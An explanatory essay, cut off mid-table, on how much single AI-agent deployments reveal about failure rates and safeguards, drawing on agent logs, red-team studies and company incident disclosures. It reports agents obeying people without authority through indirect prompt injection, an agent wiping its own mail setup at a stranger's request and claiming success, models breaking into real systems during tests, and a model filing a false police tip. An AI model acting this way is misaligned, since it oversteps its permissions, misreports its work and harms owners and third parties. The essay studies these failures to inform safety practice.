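# Single-deployment case studies as evidence for AI safety practice

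## What a single-deployment report is

A single-deployment report is an account of safety or reliability drawn from one AI agent system in real use. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps, such as sending emails, editing files or running commands. Much of the practical advice on running agents safely comes from people who built one such system, used it for weeks or months, then described what went wrong and which safeguards they added. Most readers of these reports run a different system, with other users, tools and permissions, so they have to judge how much of the advice applies to them.

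In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST also asked people who build and run agents for case studies from their own experience. It said the answers may inform its technical guidelines, so lessons from a single office could reach other organizations.

### An agent with one owner

One example of a deployment is an office assistant agent that reads its owner's inbox and calendar, drafts replies and books meetings. Its owner has set it up so that no email is sent until she has read and approved the draft. The deployment consists of the model, the software that connects it to tools, the mailbox, the permissions, and the owner and her habits. The same assistant in a hospital ward would be a different deployment, even if the model were unchanged.

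The owner is the agent's principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should act on. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in much the same way. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests matter but who have no authority to give orders. It also distinguishes operators, who build a product on the model, from users, who talk to it, and notes that one person can be both, as the owner is here.

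Suppose a supplier emails the inbox and asks for last year's invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. The supplier is not a principal, so under Anthropic's rule the model should treat the request as information about what the email contains and decide what to do from its owner's instructions. An agent that forwards the invoices anyway has obeyed someone without authority, which an agent running a warehouse could also do. Obeying someone without authority is a threat category, a kind of failure or attack described without one system's details. Security researchers call the deliberate version indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

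A control is a specific safeguard meant to prevent, limit or detect a threat. The owner's button is one, and NIST lists approvals for consequential actions among its examples of human oversight. How well the button works depends on the office where it is used. It stops the invoices only if the owner reads her drafts. If the agent deletes a meeting because of the supplier's email, the button does nothing, because no email goes out. It also doesn't help when the owner herself gives the bad instruction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with agents, notes that an agent can carry out a dangerous order exactly as given because it came from a trusted, logged-in user.

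### Other studies of the same assistant

If the owner kept her logs for four months and published her findings, she would have written a single-deployment report. Other people could study the same assistant and produce something quite different.

An incident report works backwards from one event. If the invoices had gone out, an investigator would want to know which tools the agent had, which versions they were, and what they returned. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports document the tools and that developers retain the record of each interaction with them. Incident reports don't cover the weeks when nothing went wrong. The owner's four-month account should include those weeks, and they are much of what makes it more valuable than a collection of incident reports.

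In a red-team study, the investigators play the attacker. They would write fifty variants of the supplier's email and record which ones got through. The owner would learn what a determined attacker can do to her assistant. But the number of successes reflects how hard the investigators tried, so it doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary use.

A benchmark scores many systems on a fixed set of tasks by the same rules. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a paper that grew out of work on IBM's CUGA agent, lists what the AppWorld benchmark offers and a production log rarely does: an authoritative pass or fail on every task, graded difficulty, and cleanly separated tasks for developing and testing a system. The owner has none of these, so when a draft seems odd to her, she has to decide for herself whether it counts as a failure.

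The study most easily confused with hers is the controlled single-case experiment, which also looks at one case. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016) distinguish the two for the behavioural sciences in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*. In a single-case experiment, the investigator deliberately manipulates an intervention across several phases and measures the outcome repeatedly in each. The owner, for example, might switch her approval step off and on in alternate fortnights and count the emails that reach the wrong person. In medicine this design is called an N-of-1 trial, and one patient is enough to learn whether a drug helps that patient. A case description is usually retrospective and involves no manipulation. Tate and colleagues place the A-B design between the two. It has a baseline phase followed by an intervention phase, with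 measurement during both. They rate its evidence about causes as weak, since other events, or plain change over time, could explain the difference. By this classification, the agent reports described below are case descriptions, although their logs are far better than a clinician's notes.

### What N counts

Internal validity is how well a study supports a causal claim about the system it studied. For example, the owner's misdirected emails may have fallen because of the approval step, or because she learned to phrase her requests better in the same months. External validity is how far the conclusion holds in systems the study did not examine. A causal claim's external validity depends on its internal validity, because if the approval step did not cause the drop in her office, there is no effect to generalize to other offices.

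Agent logs make external validity look better than it is, because thousands of events look like a large sample. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating data points that depend on one another as if they were independent. Taking two blood samples from every rat gives twice as many observations as rats, but the sample size is still the number of rats, as *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* explains. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) found pseudoreplication in 46% of a random sample of published experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit.

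Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to that survey, gives the example that best fits agents. To estimate the average height in a city, someone could measure a hundred people picked at random, or ten people from each of ten families. Relatives resemble each other in genes and diet, so the second method understates the true spread of heights and makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The log of a single deployment is worse than either, like a sample of a hundred people from one family, because every event shares the same model, instructions, tools and owner.

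Logging more events in a single deployment reduces only part of the error in estimating the average failure rate across deployments. Suppose that each deployment has its own failure rate, and that these rates vary around the overall average with variance τ². An estimate of that average from n events in one deployment has an error variance of roughly τ² + σ²/n, where σ² is the noise from one event to the next. More logging shrinks only σ²/n. For illustration, suppose the average rate is 2% and the standard deviation across deployments is 1.5 percentage points. Going from 100 events to 10,000 cuts the noise from 1.4 points to 0.14, but the total error falls only from about 2.1 points to 1.5, where it would stay even with a million events. Estimating τ requires at least two deployments. The formula also assumes that the deployment was picked at random, so it understates the error when people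 choose to write up their own agents.

Jordan agrees with Lazic and colleagues that repeated measurements of one mouse are good evidence about that mouse, and concludes that whether a study is pseudoreplicated "depends on its scope". The owner of an assistant may likewise learn a great deal about it from ten thousand logged events, at least until she changes the model. But for a claim about anyone else's assistant, a single-deployment report has N=1, however many events its author logged.

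### Alzahrani's 115 days

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) is a real example, and more complicated than the office assistant. Alzahrani, a physician-scientist in preventive medicine at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, described his own work with a research agent from 31 January to 25 May 2026. He reached the agent through a Discord channel connected to a workspace on a rented server, where it had persistent memory files, command-line access, code repositories, scheduled jobs and outside services. He used it for manuscripts, teaching material, software and administration, but kept scientific judgement and public-facing decisions for himself. The workspace held 17 directories for specialised agent roles, but his main analysis covers only the main agent. He set out to study the whole deployment, including himself.

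| What he counted | How he got the number | The limit he states |
|---|---|---|
| 75,671 records | Log entries left after removing duplicates | Depends on the software that read the logs |
| 96 active days out of 115 | Days with at least one recoverable event from the main agent | A lower bound, since recoverable logs start on 2 February |
| 579.7 hours of system activity | Gaps between events, each capped at 30 minutes, added up | Not human working time; a 60-minute cap gives 674.1 hours |
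| 482 completed or delivered outputs | Keywords and rules applied to dated notes | He did not systematically count abandoned or failed work |
| 889 failure, verification, correction or protocol events | Keywords and rules applied to memory and lesson files | He coded them himself; they need independent coding |

The last row matters most for safety, but it is also the least reliable. Its 889 events include duplicate messages and broken software releases, but also routine checks before or after an action, errors that somebody caught and fixed, and new rules that Alzahrani added to the agent's instructions. A month with more of these events might be a month of more failures or of more careful checking, and readers can't tell which from the total. In the main text, Alzahrani divides 889 by 96 active days and reports 9.26 events per active day, but in his supplement he rightly warns that the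 total "should not be used as a rate until classified". He found the events by searching notes that he and the agent had written, so the total omits any failure that neither of them wrote down.

Even the raw logs can be misread. They contain 18,596 tool-result messages but only 2,385 tool-call events, although a tool normally returns a result only after a call. The logs probably record the two differently, so readers can't assume that either figure is the number of actions.

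Alzahrani acknowledges that he had no comparison group, no baseline period and no list of outputs fixed in advance, and he says that causal claims about productivity would be inappropriate. He adds that the volume of interaction did not show any reduction in human input. His discussion nonetheless opens with the "principal finding" that the agent infrastructure expanded the capacity and scope of academic work, which is a causal claim that requires a baseline. The figures he cites in support (active days, records, events per day, kinds of output) show heavy use across many sorts of work. Elsewhere he calls breadth the defensible finding, and that seems to be as much as his evidence supports.

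He also acknowledges that he was user, designer, data source, analyst and beneficiary at once. Each role affects the numbers. As designer he added the safety rules that he later counted, and as analyst he decided what would count as an event. As beneficiary he had reason to favor the result, and he discloses that the inventory includes files from his own research-methodology venture. There is no sign of bad faith, and he proposes an independent audit of a subsample of the events and a separate tally of abandoned work. But until someone else has coded those events, the findings depend on how he classified his own notes, with an interest in the result.

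Other single-deployment reports have the same overlap of roles. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) covers eight incidents over ten days with one agent on one message-dispatch system, and one of its authors did all the coding and was also a participant. Helwig's *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports on the memory software around a coding agent that he had used on one project since January. He logged 78,933 runs of the software's small automatic scripts but still labelled his evidence N=1 and self-reported. The agent had helped build the software, derived every number in the paper from the logs, and helped with the drafting.

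### Why people write them

Single-deployment reports are compromised evidence, but most proper tests cover only short tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a controlled study of nine models, argues that benchmarks consist largely of short and medium tasks, while production work requires about ten times as many dependent steps. It projects reliability of 0.42 at the task lengths of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 0.24 at a hundred steps. A score from short tasks can therefore mislead the owner of an agent that works all day.

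Real use also reveals faults that no test author thought to test for. On the first day Helwig measured the delay his memory software added to each prompt, it was 11.3 seconds against a budget of 3. The software was trying a network address on which the local model server did not listen, and a health check used different settings from the real requests, which forced the server to reload the model twice each time. His 580 automated tests ran entirely offline, so they could not have found either cause. He also describes three sessions in a row in which the agent proposed building a component that the project already had, although it had the design documents each time. A test that ends after one session cannot show that a mistake recurs in later ones.

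Months of use also show the setting in which an agent works. In Alzahrani's workspace, the memory that carried research context from day to day also held safety rules and records of past mistakes, and he points out that credentials, unpublished projects and messages from collaborators can be stored in the same place. A benchmark designer would have to invent this mixture, which Alzahrani already had because he worked there. *Springdrift* (2026), an account of 23 days with a long-running agent, likewise reports behaviour that spans sessions and communication channels, but describes its evidence as limited and calls for comparisons across several instances and operators.

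*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), one of the studies that cover many deployments, combines 20 interview-based case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, across 26 domains. It found, for instance, that 68% of production agents run at most ten steps before a human intervenes, which no single owner could learn from her own logs. But in interviews and questionnaires, practitioners report only what they remember and choose to mention, and they are unlikely to bring up a misdirected network request that adds two seconds to each call.

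## What one deployment shows about whether a failure can happen, and how often

Suppose that the office assistant one day attaches last year's invoices to a reply to the supplier, and its owner approves the draft without reading it. From this one email, she now knows that her assistant can obey someone without authority, but not whether it will happen again next week or once in ten years. Similarly, readers of a single-deployment report can learn that a failure is possible, but they learn little about how often to expect it, especially in their own systems.

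### A single exception

A single exception refutes a claim such as "an agent like this never sends documents to a stranger", but no period without an exception can prove it, however long, because one could still happen later.

To estimate a rate, the owner also needs a denominator, which is the number of occasions on which the event could have occurred. Even with a denominator, a single event gives a very imprecise estimate. If she counted one bad email among 1,000, and the emails were independent of one another, the true rate could be as low as one in 19,500 or as high as one in 210, with 95% confidence at each end. That would be enough to reject a vendor's promise of one in a million, but the two ends differ by a factor of more than 90. She couldn't calculate even this range if she never counted the good emails.

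Social scientists have long argued over how much one case can show. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) quotes a dictionary of sociology, according to which a case study can suggest hypotheses but cannot provide reliable information about a broader class. Flyvbjerg replies that this depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. His main example is Aristotle's view that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo argued against it by imagining two equal weights falling side by side. Stuck together, they make one body of double the weight, which on Aristotle's view should now fall faster. Half a century later, the invention of the air pump let people drop a piece of metal and a feather in a vacuum, where they fall at the same speed. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. Metal and feathers are extremes, so a law that holds for both should hold for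 almost anything in between, and nobody needed to test a random sample of materials.

He gives a similar example from sociology. In the 1960s, Goldthorpe and his colleagues tested the thesis that well-paid workers were losing their class identity. They chose Luton, a prosperous English industrial town, because the thesis was most likely to hold there. They found an independent working-class culture, so the thesis would probably fail in less favorable places too.

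Both examples go beyond refutation by extending a finding from one case to others. This is harder to do with agents than with falling bodies, because a feather in a vacuum falls the same way every time. A language model may refuse a request one day and carry it out the next, so an agent that behaved well once, even under extreme conditions, may behave badly on the next attempt. The half of Flyvbjerg's argument about refutation doesn't depend on consistent behavior, so it applies to agents with little adjustment.

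Robert Yin, who wrote a standard textbook on case study research, distinguishes statistical from analytic generalization. Statistical generalization goes from a sample to a population, as when a pollster questions a thousand voters to estimate the views of a country. Analytic generalization goes from a case to a theoretical proposition, which further cases can support or contradict. The forwarded invoices are useless as a sample of office assistants, but they support the proposition that an agent which reads outside mail and can send files may treat a stranger's request as its owner's. Another operator can check whether her agent does both, and if it does, she has reason to worry, though she can't infer from the proposition how often the failure happens.

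### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) designed a study to search for exceptions. They ran six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory, tools and scheduled jobs. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with its own storage and email account, and talked to people and other agents on Discord. The agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instruction files.

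Twenty AI researchers, all volunteers, then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, and the organizers encouraged them to find ways to break the systems. The paper presents eleven case studies of failures, although its methods section refers to ten. The cases include agents obeying people other than their owners, an attacker impersonating an owner, runaway use of computing resources, and agents reporting success when the task had failed.

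Shapira and colleagues write that showing a system is robust typically takes a great deal of positive evidence, but demonstrating a vulnerability "requires only a single concrete counterexample". They add that they did not set out to estimate failure rates.

Their first case is one such counterexample. Natalie, one of the researchers, asked Ash, another researcher's agent, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the reset was complete. Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall the mail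 software by hand. When he opened the mailbox on the provider's website, the email was still there.

In Shapira and colleagues' account, Ash destroyed the mail setup on its own machine and lost its access to email, but the provider's mailbox survived. Their statement that Ash blew up its own mail server therefore claims more than the account supports. A counterexample refutes only the claims it contradicts. Ash's reset contradicts the claim that an agent of this kind will not destroy something its owner needs at someone else's request. It also contradicts the claim that a confirmation step prevents rash actions, since Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. It does not show that an agent can erase mail from a provider's servers.

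The case also doesn't establish why Ash did it. Shapira and colleagues blame a lack of common sense and compare the episode to the frame problem, an old problem in AI of representing what an action changes and what it doesn't. The missing delete tool and Natalie's persistence may explain just as much. The reset is still a counterexample whichever explanation is right.

The paper also describes five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing. Eleven successes and five failures don't establish that 69% of attacks work, because the paper describes only some of the failed attempts, and the researchers could try an approach as often as they liked, changing it each time. The scarcity of failures by agents working unattended also isn't evidence that such failures are rare. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative, and scheduled jobs frequently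 failed to run, so there were few occasions for these failures to occur.

### Unusual conditions, chosen cases and repaired faults

An operator may object that no sensible person would give an agent unrestricted command-line access and then invite twenty people to attack it, as happened with Ash. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the system was at an early stage of development. The objection is sound for some claims about what an agent is able to do. If an operator's agent can only read mail and save drafts, she can still say that it cannot wipe her mail software, because Ash was able to do more than her agent can. She cannot, however, claim that her agent would know better if it had the same access, at least if her only reason is that agents have good sense.

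Flyvbjerg's idea of a critical case helps to judge how far a failure applies to other systems. Most people would expect a permissive system to fail, so such a failure gives the operator of a strict system only weak grounds for alarm. If an agent wiped its owner's mail setup despite narrow permissions and a working approval step, operators of looser systems could learn much more from it. The deployment in *Agents of Chaos* is close to the permissive extreme, and its failures apply most directly to the many people who run OpenClaw with default settings on a personal machine. The paper notes that such an agent can by default access all the files, credentials and services on that machine, which is more access than Ash had.

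The same reasoning applies to a set of incidents at Anthropic. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for public release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. These conditions are unlike ordinary office use. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure nine days earlier, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler seems right to have advised its readers that two disclosures do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

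Published cases are also a selected sample, because people write papers about failures and not about agents that answered their mail correctly. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often a failure happens, but they can still show that it is possible, because a selected event still happened. Selection also affects the mix of failures reported. Shapira and colleagues call their eleven cases representative, but their design can't support that word, since the cases depend on what twenty volunteers thought of trying. If four of the eleven cases involved leaked information, it would not follow that leaks make up about a third of agent failures.

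Selection also makes good documentation more important. Someone who searches a million transcripts for strange behaviour will find some that merely look strange because of a logging error or a misread message. A counterexample needs evidence independent of the agent's own report. In Ash's case, Chris looked at the mailbox himself, and the researchers published the full log of the Discord conversations. A two-sentence description from a company that withholds the details is weaker evidence, even if the company is honest.

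Finally, the fault may no longer exist. The OpenClaw developers fixed some of the scheduling bugs during the study, and Shapira and colleagues upgraded on 10 February. How much a repair changes depends on the kind of fault. If a program crashed on a certain character, its author can correct the line, add a test with that character and be fairly sure that the same crash won't return. The counterexample then applies only to people who still run the old version. Ash's choice of a "nuclear" solution has no comparable line to correct. A new model or an added instruction might make such choices rarer, but the owner would need new evidence to know whether it had, and the old case would remain proof that systems of this kind can fail in this way.

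### Two months of counted failures

*Agents of Chaos* reports failures but not the number of occasions on which they could have occurred. Helwig reports that number for his memory software, which makes the software the better test of what one deployment can show about failure rates. It stores documents, past decisions and abandoned approaches for a coding agent, and inserts reminders into the agent's prompts when they seem relevant. Its automatic scripts run when a session starts or ends and whenever a prompt arrives. From 2 July 2026, each script added a row to a log every time it ran, before doing its work. A health check at the start of each session looked for scripts that had failed or had left no row.

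By 30 August the log held 78,933 runs and 85 failures. Helwig sorted the failures by cause:

| Dates in 2026 | Failures | Cause | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 20 | The default text encoding on Windows could not handle real transcripts | Strict use of one encoding (UTF-8) throughout |
| 2–6 July | 34 | A fault in the text-search table, and scripts competing for the same database | A limit on the search query |
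| 7–20 July | 13 | Scripts stopped when they tried to send a message to a program that had already closed | Code that ignores such messages and carries on |
| 15–17 July | 4 | Overlapping runs created duplicate entries | Nothing that Helwig could identify |
| 8 July–10 August | 14 | Control characters in stored text broke the search | Removal of these characters from incoming text |

Over the two months, about 1.1 runs in every thousand failed, or 1.4 a day, but this average doesn't represent either the early or the later period. Between 2 and 21 July there were 84 failures, about 4.2 a day. In the next 40 days there was only one, and there were none in the last 20. Someone about to install this software could reasonably expect about 4.2 failures a day, while someone who has already spent a month removing its faults could expect almost none.

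The table also shows that 85 overstates the amount of evidence. The 20 failures on the first day occurred in four scripts, but one encoding problem caused them all, and a user with another operating system might have had none. The record contains about five observations that help estimate how many faults new memory software is likely to have.

Helwig reads the falling numbers as a sign that the software matured, and he can point to a repair for most of the causes. The duplicate entries stopped without a repair, which he attributes to luck. The log alone can't show what each part of the software contributes, so he has registered a plan to switch the parts off in turn.

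### What a clean record rules out

For ten days in August, Helwig recorded every prompt and every reminder that his software inserted. The software classified 14 of the 68 prompts as showing an intention to build, investigate or decide something. It inserted three reminders on those 14 prompts, and Helwig judged all three relevant. It inserted none on the other 54, where a reminder would have been a false alarm.

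Software can produce no failures in 54 attempts even if its true failure rate is above zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n = 54 it is 5.4%, so if the software misfired on more than 5.4% of such prompts, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 54 attempts. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

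Under this rule, the owner of the office assistant needs about 3,000 emails without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. At 20 emails a day that takes 150 days, during which she must not change the model, the instructions or the tools. Most single deployments will never handle enough cases to support such a claim about rare and serious failures.

The three relevant reminders provide even less evidence. If a share p of all reminders is relevant, the chance that all three are relevant is p³, which is about 5% when p is 37%. The record is therefore consistent with software whose reminders are irrelevant more than half the time. A reminder can also be relevant without being useful. Helwig found that two of the three had gone into automatic messages that required no decision from anyone, so only one had reached a point where somebody could use it.

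A small sample can be enough to detect a large change. Before Helwig added his relevance filter, one type of reminder appeared on roughly four in five prompts of the kind he wanted to help with, and most of these reminders were noise. At that rate, the 14 such prompts after the change would have produced about 11 unwanted reminders, but he saw none. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size. The earlier rate is the weak point, because Helwig did not keep the number of prompts it was based on.

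The calculation for the 20 days without a failed script uses time instead of attempts. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per day, the chance of 20 clean days is e^(−20λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 0.15. The record is therefore compatible with about one failure a week. The count starts on the day after the last failure, which is valid because the formula holds for the time since the last failure, measured back from any date fixed in advance. It would not hold if Helwig had waited for a quiet spell before writing his paper, and people prefer to publish when things are going well.

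Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, so pseudoreplication (counting related prompts as independent observations) can make these bounds too low. If the 54 prompts came from nine sessions, and all the prompts in a session would have had the same outcome, there would be only nine independent observations and the upper bound would rise from 5.4% to 28%.

Assuming a constant rate is no safer. In the ten August days, Helwig's scripts ran only 2,121 times, about a sixth of the usual daily load, because the period included several idle days and a network outage. If failures depend on use rather than on the calendar, zero failures in 2,121 runs gives an upper bound of 1.4 failures per thousand runs, which is higher than the average of 1.1 for the whole two months. The ten days alone therefore can't show that the software had become more reliable than its two-month average, which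 includes the bad weeks in July.

It also matters whether a failure could have occurred at all. The software is designed to skip its search on the 54 prompts without a relevant intention, so it had nothing to insert. The absence of failures on those prompts mostly confirms that the skip works. The other 14 prompts are a harder test, of whether the software inserts something irrelevant when it does search, and they give an upper bound of 19% on the rate of that failure. If the software wrongly classified a prompt as unimportant, that prompt would count among the 54 successes even though the agent might have needed a reminder.

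It is important to check what a report counts as a failure, because a script can finish without an error even though the agent never receives its reminder. Helwig's summary of the ten days reports no failed runs, but on one of those days a search took 10.3 seconds, and the scripts' time limit at the start of the period was 3 seconds. He also describes a prompt for which the software prepared reminders and then lost them because they took 8.1 seconds.

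### The spread between deployments

These bounds apply to Helwig's own installation. To use them elsewhere, one also has to know how much failure rates vary between deployments. Rates cannot fall below zero and often differ by multiples, so it makes sense to work with their logarithms.

Suppose the natural logarithms of failure rates are normally distributed across deployments, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the logarithms for two randomly chosen deployments then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and 95% of the time it is within 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 in either direction. The two failure rates are therefore within a factor of e^2.77, or about 16, of each other 95% of the time. Helwig's deployment had 1.1 failures per thousand runs. Even if that rate were known exactly, another deployment could plausibly have anything from 0.07 to 17 failures per thousand runs.

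The standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, and the usefulness of a borrowed rate depends on it. With 0.5, the factor is 4, and the borrowed rate would be a useful rough guide. With 2, the factor is about 256, and the borrowed rate would be nearly worthless. A single deployment can't show which value is right, because estimating a standard deviation takes at least two observations.

A second deployment makes it possible to estimate the standard deviation, but the estimate is hardly useful. Under the same normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With ten deployments, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. These would have to be separate deployments. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* shared a framework, a group of researchers and a set of attackers, and four of them also ran on the same model, so the variation among them would understate how much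 agents differ in the world at large.

There is a hint in Helwig's record that rates could vary widely between deployments. His own rate fell by a factor of about 170 between the first 20 days and the following 40, although the owner, project and computer stayed the same. This is change over time rather than variation between deployments, but deployments differ in age, and each has its own operating system, documents and habits of use. If one installation can vary this much within two months, there is little reason to expect another to match its average.

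### Failures that nobody recorded

Every calculation so far assumes that each failure leaves a trace and that somebody finds it. If the log records only a fraction d of failures, the recorded rate is d times the true rate, so the upper bound from a clean record has to be divided by d to give a bound on the true rate. If the log records half of all failures, the upper bound after zero observations doubles, from 5.4% to 10.8% for the 54 prompts and from 0.15 to 0.30 failures a day for the 20 clean days. If it records a tenth, the bound for the 20 clean days rises to 1.5 failures a day, which is about the average for the whole two months. If d is unknown, a clean record gives no useful upper bound on the true rate.

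Helwig says that none of his 85 failures was silent, meaning that every failure he knows of appeared in the log and he discovered none by other means. That is a good sign, but he would not know about a failure that left no trace. His examples of how this could happen include a script crashing before it writes its row and the log breaking down. His claim covers only the types of failure he listed in advance.

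Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a serious search can miss incidents. The July disclosure followed a review of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, in which the company found six affected runs, grouped into three incidents. The review had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. In August, while collecting material for outside investigators, Anthropic found these transcripts and, in them, a fourth incident from January. A rate calculated from the July figures, about four affected runs per 100,000, would have been unreliable because the missing transcripts left both counts incomplete.

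The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse, which is fairly good evidence that few such break-ins remain undetected in those transcripts. It is weaker evidence about less serious actions, or about any that the scan and the reviewing model would both overlook. Anthropic also could not have relied on the victims to report the break-ins. In July, according to Fortune (2026), none of the affected organizations had noticed the intrusions before the company told them.

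Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of less serious behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. In one such case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in, but did not mention forms.

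Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police dated the tip to 18 July and said Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic therefore went 72 days without knowing what its model had done, even though it held the transcripts. The police learned where the tip came from only in the week of Anthropic's publication, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, and called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, which limited the harm but also removed a chance of earlier discovery. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact, a necessary qualification because other cases may remain undiscovered.

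A delay this long weakens claims about recent improvement the most. A failure from yesterday has had one day to come to light, whereas a failure from the spring has had months, so the latest part of any record tends to show fewer failures than occurred. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 72 days, for example, twenty days without a known failure would provide only as much evidence as 2.5 days of complete observation, and the upper bound would rise from 0.15 failures a day to about 1.2. Helwig's crashed scripts avoid this problem because his log records them at once. But it might affect a reminder that misled his agent without anyone noticing, or an email that the office assistant sent to the wrong person, who never replied.

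An owner can estimate what share of failures go unlogged by deliberately causing some, such as sending a test email to a wrong address, and counting how many she or her software notices. If they notice all 20 of 20 independent test failures, she can be 95% confident that they would notice at least 86% of similar failures. The test doesn't show how often they would miss kinds of failure she didn't think to include.

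## Whether a control caused the improvement reported with it

Suppose the office assistant sends five emails to the wrong people in one week. Its owner adds the approval step, and the next week only two emails go to the wrong people. She concludes that the approval step works and recommends it in her report.

She argues that the assistant made mistakes, she added an approval step, and the mistakes became fewer. All of this can be true and her conclusion still false, because she also assumes that the second week would have been as bad as the first without the approval step. She can't observe that version of the second week, so she uses the first week in its place. The drop she measured is therefore the effect of the approval step plus any change that would have happened anyway. If the assistant would have made two mistakes in the second week regardless, the approval step had no effect.

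### Other reasons why failures fall

The provider may have replaced the model behind the assistant that same week, and the owner may have learned to give full names instead of first names. Helwig lists both kinds of change among the limitations of his study. His eight months of work spanned several generations of models, and his tools and skill improved during that time.

The workload may have changed too. In a week of internal meetings, the assistant sends few emails to outsiders and has few chances to misdirect one. Dividing the errors by the number of emails corrects for volume, but not for how difficult the emails were.

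A less obvious explanation is regression to the mean. People tend to add controls after a bad spell, and bad spells are partly bad luck, so some improvement is likely even if the control does nothing. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, describes the same problem in medicine. Patients who join a programme because of unusually high values will probably have lower values at the next measurement even without treatment, and evaluators often credit the programme. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors who enrol people in a heart-disease programme after a heart attack and then compare the patients' costs with the previous year's. Those costs would have fallen anyway, because the previous year included the hospital stay.

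The effect can be large. Suppose the assistant misdirects two emails a week on average, at random, and the owner adds a control after the first week with five or more. About one week in 19 has that many, and those weeks average 5.4 errors (assuming a Poisson distribution). The following week will have two on average, so a control that does nothing will seem to cut errors by 63%.

People also tend to fix several things at once after an incident. After Helwig's agent proposed building an existing component in three consecutive sessions, he required it to consult an inventory before proposing anything new, and he had his software insert a warning that named the component. The proposals stopped, but he says he can't tell how much each change contributed.

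Finally, the way incidents are counted may have changed. In *Impact of an enhanced sobriety checkpoints programme and publicity campaign*, a study of road safety in León, Mexico, police records showed an immediate 35% drop in collisions when the programme began, but insurance records showed no significant change. Whether the programme seemed to work would have depended on which records an evaluator used. In the office assistant example, the owner may stop checking her sent mail for mistakes once she has an approval step, because she believes she has already caught them. She would then find fewer mistakes even if the assistant sent as many as before.

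Some before-and-after comparisons are still convincing. Helwig's repairs to his slow reminders cut the delay on each prompt from 11.3 seconds to 1.6. He had traced the delay to specific faults in the software, and the local server answered in 57 milliseconds. Luck or a lighter workload is very unlikely to explain such a large drop when the mechanism is known. Controls on an agent's judgement rarely allow this kind of check, because nobody can time the part of the agent that made a bad decision.

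### The Governor study

Governor is a control for agents that get stuck. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) studied 347 task records from DunCrew, an agent system that runs on its user's computer. Deng classified every step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and looked for patterns associated with failure. Governor checks for such patterns while the agent works. After 12 exploring steps in a row, for example, it adds an instruction to stop and try something else to the agent's next prompt. Governor can't block an action, and the model may not follow the instruction.

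Deng turned on Governor on 31 March 2026 and compared the four days before with the four days after. Tokens, in the table below, are the units of text a model reads and writes.

| Group | Traces | Success rate | Mean tokens | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Governor | 101 | 88.1% | 275,000 | 22.2 |
| After, all traces | 246 | 94.3% | 154,000 | 14.0 |
| After, at least one rule fired | 193 | 96.4% | 179,000 | 16.3 |
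| After, no rule fired | 53 | 86.8% | 65,000 | 5.6 |

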